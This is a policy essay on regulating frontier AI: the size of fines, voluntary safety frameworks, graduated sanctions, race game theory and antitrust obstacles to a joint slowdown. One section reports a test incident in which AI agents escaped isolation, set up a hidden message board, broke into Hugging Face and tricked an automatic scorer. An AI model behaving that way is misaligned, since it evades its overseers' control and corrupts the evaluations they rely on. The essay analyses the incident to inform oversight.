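The most severe sanction is exclusion from a market. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and the American directive of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline within days. A farmer banished from a village can no longer take water from its canal, but a developer shut out of Europe can keep training models in Texas. Europeans would lose a product and still face the risk of a catastrophe. Their inspectors might also lose access to the company, which is a good reason to keep offenders in the group for as long as possible.

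### Are the fines large enough?

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out SB 53's penalties. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for making certain false statements, or for breaking its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) gives New York's attorney general a similar power under the RAISE Act. In the European Union, the maximum fine is a share of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

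| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |

New York's fines are graduated in Ostrom's sense because they rise with repeated violations, but they stop rising at a level that a large developer would barely notice. Amendments cut the maximum fine in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly. New York's maximums were also once higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

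Suppose a developer gains $500 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 50% chance of getting caught. If it cares only about money, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. A $1 million fine would cost it $500,000 on average, a thousandth of what it gains. If its turnover is $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, which would cost it $750 million on average and so be enough to deter it.

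The European deterrent depends on favourable assumptions. Skipping the safeguard becomes profitable again if the chance of getting caught falls below one in three, or if the Commission usually imposes a fifth of the maximum fine, which would bring the average cost down to $150 million. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion faces a maximum fine of only about $30 million, although its models may be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

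In California, prosecutors could count several violations, but in this example they would need more than 1,000. Making the developer surrender its profits would not be enough either, because it would still keep the $500 million half the time, for an average gain of $250 million.

A weak fine may even be worse than none. Cardenas (2000) reports experiments in Colombia on the use of a shared environment, in which a modestly enforced government rule left participants worse off, although standard theory predicted it would help them. They seem to have thought less about the group once an outside authority was policing them. A developer's managers might similarly come to treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a test.

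The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because companies have reasons to obey the law besides the fine. Many engineers would refuse to hide a dangerous result, and a court's finding that a developer had lied about safety could cost it far more in lost customers than the fine. These motives are the corporate equivalent of the Castellón farmers' honesty, and a small fine can support them. But they are probably weakest when a company believes it will lose the race to a competitor unless it cuts corners.

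### Fines that nobody could pay

Larger fines for causing a catastrophe would fail for the same reason as liability, because a court cannot take more than the company has. Suppose a precaution would cut a developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and that a court could confiscate the whole company, worth $1 trillion, after a catastrophe. The precaution would save the developer an average of $5 billion a year in penalties, whether the catastrophe would cost the world $2 trillion or $100 trillion. If the precaution cost $50 billion a year, the developer would refuse it.

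If the catastrophe would also destroy the company, even that $5 billion disappears. Prison sentences for executives have a similar weakness. They might deter an executive from risking a smaller disaster, but one who expects to die in a catastrophe, or doesn't believe it will happen, has no reason to fear prison.

A penalty therefore has to apply to careless conduct before any harm occurs, as it can for a missed test or an unguarded model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) partly does this, because a developer can break the law without hurting anybody. But its fines are very small compared with the danger. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, while the act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

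The European fine would also fail to make developers take the most expensive precautions. A developer that saves $50 billion a year by omitting a precaution would rather pay a $1.5 billion fine, even if it were certain to get caught. Fines can secure tests and reports, which cost little compared with a developer's turnover, but a long pause would need an order backed by the power to shut down the work.

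### Promises without penalties

Criticism is the only penalty for breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

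METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. xAI said it would publish a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August. Mistral and Zhipu AI were among the signatories that had published no framework by the Paris summit.

In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 of the published frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. In its ratings that summer, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no company a grade above C+ overall or above D for its plans to prevent existential disasters.

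The commitments contained no penalties, and nobody fined the companies that were late. Public pressure got most signatories to publish something within a year, which is a real achievement for a voluntary promise, but it was much less effective at making the contents demanding. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute's findings in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

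California's SB 53 has since made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives the promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company can avoid a violation by wording its framework vaguely, or by rewriting it and publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the accusation, and the dispute was about which safeguards its own framework required. In Valencia, the farmers wrote the rules together, so no farmer could escape a fine by rewriting his own. A minimum standard for every AI developer would close this loophole.

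### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but AI agents running on them exploited a shared software service to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

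METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour without taking payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. The agents most often attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response.

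The early breaches were small and visible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the software service, security staff opened an incident. They rebuilt the service, which also removed the message board, but they did not understand the board's significance. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

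Graduated sanctions could interrupt this kind of sequence. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access in May, a regulator could have asked for an explanation and made the company fix the problem before running more tests. But the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was, and a regulator might have received thousands of similar reports that month and ignored the important one. OpenAI had no duty to report the access, and KQED reports that SB 53 did not require it to report even the break-in.

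The fastest consequences were those OpenAI imposed on itself. It called the incident a "warning shot", isolated the model that had led the attack, delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened its controls. These steps probably cost much more than $1 million, which is evidence that a company can respond seriously without a large fine. But OpenAI took them after the harm, and another developer might not have taken them.

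Governments moved more slowly. A coalition of 15 American states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, after disclosing only 27 publicly.

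California based the case on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That penalty would be $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. A fine that a company cannot predict within a factor of 10,000 cannot easily deter it, so the court orders may matter more.

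In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman's reply that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. This is a weak defence of OpenAI's safeguards, but it raises a real difficulty with sanctions. A penalty reassures the other members of a group only if they expect anyone who does the same thing to be penalised. If the penalty falls mainly on the company whose incident became public, the others learn to hide their own incidents.

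The European Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can impose its large fines only if the AI Act applies, and legal experts doubt that it does because the Act exempts research. If they are right, the strongest financial penalty in the table would not cover one of the most serious incidents so far.

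### Light penalties early, immediate stops for the worst

Regulators could use Ostrom's small first penalties for breaches that come long before a catastrophe, and reserve an immediate stop for the gravest cases.

| Breach | First response | If the developer repeats or hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Late incident report | Public notice and a new deadline | A fine that rises with turnover |
| Missed safety test | No release until the developer completes the test | A larger fine, and outside testers at the developer's expense |
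| Release without a required safeguard | Withdrawal of the model until the developer adds it, and a fine larger than the gain | Official permission needed for every release |
| Loss of control over a highly capable model | Immediate stop to the work involved | No restart until outside evaluators agree |

Early breaches give a regulator many chances to notice a careless company. If a developer misses ten obligations a year and the regulator has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching none is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The regulator can then raise penalties several times before the carelessness leads to something worse, much as Castellón's guards dealt with hundreds of small offences a year.

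Graduated sanctions work only if the early breaches are related to the danger. A developer could file every report on time and still train a model that it cannot control. Punishing missed paperwork may therefore improve reporting without reducing the risk. Regulators should choose obligations that directly reduce the risk, such as keeping test environments isolated, and drop those that turn out not to matter.

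Hiding a problem should also cost a developer much more than having one. Suppose reporting an incident costs $20 million in delays and embarrassment, and a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming to light. The fine for hiding it must exceed $100 million to make reporting the better choice. A lighter penalty for incidents reported promptly, or none if the mistake was honest, helps keep the required fine from rising further. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low to deter hiding.

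Immediate stops are harder to use well because most of them will be false alarms. Suppose stopping a training run for two weeks costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The stop is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000, its expected benefit is 50 times its cost, but the regulator will look wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and few officials could keep their jobs with that record. American regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash in October 2018 and grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

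Treating the stop as a precaution instead of a punishment would help. The men of the village of Shiwa similarly patrolled the dikes every night of the drought without accusing anyone. A regulator and the developers could agree on the triggers in advance, such as an agent gaining control of the computers that are supposed to contain it, so that no official would have to decide under pressure whether the company was guilty. The stop could expire after two weeks unless the regulator published evidence for extending it. A fund that all the developers paid into could cover part of the cost of false alarms, which would make engineers less afraid to raise an alarm.

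## Does repeated interaction among a few rivals sustain restraint?

Few governments have created a regulator with the legal power to stop a training run. In the meantime, developers may hold back because they expect their rivals to do the same. The irrigators of Valencia met the same neighbours at the same canal every season, so a farmer who stole water could lose their cooperation for years. Frontier developers also face the same few rivals with each new model.

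### When does it pay to keep a promise?

Suppose two developers decide whether to take costly precautions each time they train a model. If both take them, each earns *R*, the reward for cooperating. If both skip them, each earns *P*, the punishment payoff. A developer that skips them while its rival takes them earns *T*, the temptation payoff, and leaves the rival with *S*, the lowest payoff. In a single round, a developer earns more by skipping the precautions whatever its rival does, just as Ostrom's herders earned more by overgrazing.

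Now suppose there are many rounds, and each developer takes the precautions until the other skips them once, then never takes them again. Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A developer that keeps its promise earns *R* every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks it earns *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays at least as well if

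δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A developer that values the next round at 0.9 of this one will therefore keep its promise, even if it is entirely selfish.

An AI race may be less favourable to restraint. If each round has a 50% chance of ending the contest, a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the required 0.5, and the promise fails. If a breach stays hidden for three rounds, the cheat collects 5 three times before its rival reacts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79. Breaches could easily stay hidden that long. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident in its own records, and OpenAI deployed four models in about the same length of time.

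| The race | Value of the next round that restraint needs | Value it has | Does restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Each round has a 50% chance of being the last | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| A breach stays hidden for three rounds | 0.79 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Hidden for three rounds, with a 15% chance that each round is the last | 0.79 | 0.77 | No |
| One breach wins the contest for good | No value is enough | 0.9 | No |

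In the last row, the cheat keeps earning 5 every round because nobody is left to punish it. A developer that expected its next model to put it permanently out of its rivals' reach would be in this position. Fear of a shared disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. If racing is so dangerous that *P* falls to −5, δ needs to be only 0.2. But *P* includes only the developers' own losses, not everyone else's.

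Restraint is easier to sustain among few rivals because each gains less by cheating. Suppose *n* equal developers share a market, one that cheats takes the whole market for one round, and competition afterwards leaves nobody with a profit. *R* is then 1/*n* of the market, *T* is all of it and *P* is zero, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum δ is 0.5 for two developers, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. It is also easier to tell who cheated in a small group.

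Ending cooperation permanently after one breach is a poor strategy when monitors make mistakes. If they wrongly report a breach in 5% of rounds, cooperation will last only about 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. Ostrom's communities avoided this by fining the offender and continuing to cooperate. Fines also meant that members did not have to retaliate by overusing the shared water themselves. By contrast, a developer that responds to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless itself increases the danger to everyone.

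### Models of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race that teams run only once. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

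When every team knows the others' skill, the leader goes only fast enough to deter the second team from taking risks to overtake it. The leader's safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives safety of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.4 and a 60% chance. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and so are races between teams that detest each other. Extra teams can also raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

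In the model, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. This need not conflict with Ostrom's case for monitoring, because the irrigators monitored whether their neighbours kept the rules, while the model concerns knowledge of how far ahead or behind a rival is. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a developer had kept its promises without revealing how capable its next AI system was, although this would be hard when the promises depend on capability.

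Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered how companies might escape such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a company cooperates if it expects to gain more by doing so, given the probability *p* that its rival will cooperate too:

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

With the payoffs above and *S* = 0, no value of *p* makes cooperation worthwhile in a single round. But if lost customers or a fine reduce *T* from 5 to 2, the company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to. If fear of a disaster also lowers *P* from 1 to 0.25, any likelihood above 20% is enough. A fairly modest change in payoffs can therefore make a small amount of trust sufficient.

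Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that favour cooperation: more trust, larger gains from cooperating, smaller losses for a company that cooperates when its rival does not, smaller gains from cheating, and a worse outcome if everybody cheats. They note that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Drug companies race to market without abandoning safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive.

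They thought repeated dealings generally make cooperation easier, but that very fast progress could make AI development more like a single round. They also admitted that their model makes cheating look easier to identify than it is. Real companies cooperate to different degrees, and a rival may be unable to tell whether one is honouring an agreement. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. OpenAI has continued to compete, but it is hard to show that it has broken the promise, because "safety-conscious" and "close" are matters of judgement.

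Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, studied a race with many rounds and a large prize at the end. Developers that skip precautions move *s* times as fast, but may lose everything in a disaster. When the prize is near and the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), the developers would all do better by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, this range is 33% to 78%.

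Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the group in the model, but that group includes only the developers. Each developer in the model is also either always safe or never safe, so none can reward restraint or punish a breach.

Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated networks of developers and found less unsafe development when a few participants had many more connections than the rest. They suggested that regulators could influence a whole industry through those few. But the handful of developers at the frontier all compete directly with one another, and in the simulations, networks in which everyone was connected to everyone else did not reduce the need for regulation.

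### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written versions of conditional cooperation into their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a similar clause, which Anthropic justified by reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

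That reasoning is sound if the danger depends on the most reckless or most advanced model, but not if the companies' risks are independent. In the example of five developers, the total risk reaches 13.5% a year if one developer's risk rises to 10%, and 21.4% if a second developer's does too. The second adds almost as much danger as the first.

The clauses are also weak threats. A Valencian farmer who stole water paid a fine, while a developer that dropped its safeguards first would lose at most some of its advantage when others followed, and the public would bear most of the added risk. Since each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, one mistaken judgement could lead several companies to relax their own.

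In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This fits the theory, which predicts that a company will drop an expensive promise its rivals have not matched. The reversal also suggests that a promise to pause is least reliable when the race is closest, which is when a pause would be most useful.

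But OpenAI then provided some evidence of restraint. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. By November, OpenAI was saying that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

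OpenAI delayed the release without waiting for its rivals to hold back, which a simple model of selfish developers would not predict. But it also had commercial reasons to delay, since customers do not want a deceptive assistant and another serious incident so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face would have badly damaged the company. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode shows that a leading developer will give up some weeks of sales over a bad test result, but it is much weaker evidence that one would stop training for a year.

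### Who wants to slow down?

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them eventually signed. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

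The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A developer that would slow down if others did must also believe that the others would, and that they believe the same of it, so it is not enough for each company to have the same worry privately. A public letter can help create these beliefs, though employees cannot commit their companies.

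In September, Amodei made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

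Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader may lose its lead by slowing down alone but can keep it by persuading everybody to slow down. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the terms a leader proposes, but it does not show that a slowdown is a bad idea. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a secure lead acts more safely.

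Later that month, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on audits, internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Audits could make later promises easier to check, but the companies had not promised to slow down.

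In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause because he thought it infeasible and feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

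Anthropic also took some steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, a delay that could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026).

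In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that the waiting period was far too short. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months. Only the longer total is close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. Even this total may overstate the time gained, because engineers can keep using older models while they wait.

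Häggström is right that 14 days would gain very little time, but their main value may be as a signal. Askell and colleagues argued that when one company shows more trust, others have reason to respond in kind, and that a small first step limits the loss if they don't. The six-week delay is a better signal because it probably requires a larger sacrifice. But calling for a law requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model, so OpenAI's support for guardrails is not yet an equal response.

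Amodei also believes that a company can gain as much from restraint as it loses. Anthropic asks new employees who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" would reduce the disadvantage of being careful before others are. It is plausible for practices such as publishing safety research, which require little sacrifice and attract engineers. But his evidence is his own recruiting experience, and engineers' approval is unlikely to make up for a company going a year without a new model.

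### May competitors agree to slow down?

A few developers could sustain restraint for the same reason that a few companies could keep prices high. Both can therefore draw scrutiny under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model and hope that others will follow, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with competitors that all of them will delay.

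This limits developers' use of repeated discussion, which greatly improved cooperation in Ostrom's experiments even without fines. Developers can lobby Congress together, and they share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But they cannot meet to agree on how fast each will improve its models without legal risk.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September 2026, alleging such an agreement. Their case rests almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague of his then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers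 treat this exchange as an offer and an acceptance. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and sincerity may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to share a test for dangerous abilities looks much legally safer under this rule than an agreement to postpone better products, but unfortunately the second would do more to slow a race.

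The government has shown little sympathy for AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Giving his personal opinion, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

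Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but several wanted the authorities to publish guidance. The Justice Department can, for example, issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). These routes seem adequate for common tests and incident reports but are less useful for a joint slowdown, because a business review letter does not stop consumers from suing.

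An exemption would let companies legally agree to wait, but it would not fix the weaknesses of the repeated game. A company that expected to win outright would still have reason to break the agreement, and Chinese developers might never join it. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. If Congress required every American developer to wait 60 days, the companies would need no agreement among themselves, and each could wait without guessing whether the others would.

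## Do groups cooperate to avoid a disaster whose threshold is unknown?

Fear of a catastrophe might make AI developers hold back even where no law requires them all to wait. In the repeated game, that fear made restraint easier to sustain, but the players knew exactly how much they would lose from a race. Nobody knows how far AI developers can go before they cause a catastrophe. Researchers have studied a similar problem with threshold public-goods games, in which players pay into a common fund and all lose money if the total falls short of a target.

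### When everybody knows the target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students into 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. The fund was to pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

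| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average kept if nobody pays | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups with a 10% chance of loss had good reason to miss the target, since reaching it would have cost them more than it saved. Preventing the loss was clearly worthwhile only for the groups with a 90% chance of loss, and half of them reached the target.

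A known target changes the incentive to free-ride. Suppose the target is €120, five players have paid in €100 between them, and the sixth still has his €40. If the group falls short, he has a 90% chance of losing whatever he kept. Paying the missing €20 leaves him with €20, while refusing leaves him with €4 on average, so even a selfish player pays. Hardin's herdsman, by contrast, gained by adding animals whatever the others did. But a player who expects the others to pay nothing has no reason to pay either, so the group faces a coordination problem in which the players have to assure one another that they will all pay.

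Communication helps groups reach a shared target. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, used the same €120 target, with a 50% chance of loss if the group missed it. Letting players announce non-binding pledges raised the number of successful groups from five in ten to seven when players started equal, and from two in ten to six when half started richer. In the successful unequal groups, the rich players paid more from the start. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results with communication, though communication did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

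### When nobody knows where the disaster begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg separated uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be from uncertainty about what would trigger it. They put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at 10 cents each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each group member. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost money. The students played only one round. Beforehand, they proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

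In groups with full information, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In other groups, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were.

| What the players did not know | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
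| The size of the loss | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| The threshold | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| Both | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Not knowing the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation because it left the incentives almost unchanged. Giving 15 chips cost a player €5.25, net of the 5-cent return on each. If the others also gave 15 each, the player avoided a loss that averaged €15 and was never less than €10.

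An uncertain threshold changes the value of each chip. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer and €1.50 to the group of ten. An expensive chip costs the buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return, so a selfish player will not buy it, even though the group would gain. The herders on Hardin's pasture face the same conflict between individual and group interest.

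The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range is *W* chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/*W* to its buyer, which covers the 95 cents only if *W* is at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using three more ranges with ten groups each. The table also includes two sets of groups from the earlier experiment.

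| Threshold | Value of an extra chip to its buyer | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the 150 | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 chips | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 chips | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 chips | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. No group in the 140–160 game had any chance, although its range was only ten chips wider. Players still gave far more than the zero that theory predicts for selfish people.

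The students in these games could communicate only by sending numbers anonymously, and they played for real only once. Ostrom's participants talked to one another and played many rounds, and talking helped them even though each could gain by overusing the shared fund. Developers' chief executives know one another and meet repeatedly, so their pledges to one another may be more reliable than the students' were.

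### Is uncertainty always so destructive?

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) again used groups of six, with €40 for each person and ten rounds of payments. Every group that knew the €120 threshold reached it. Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. These groups paid about €101 on average, and their chance of avoiding the disaster was about 42%.

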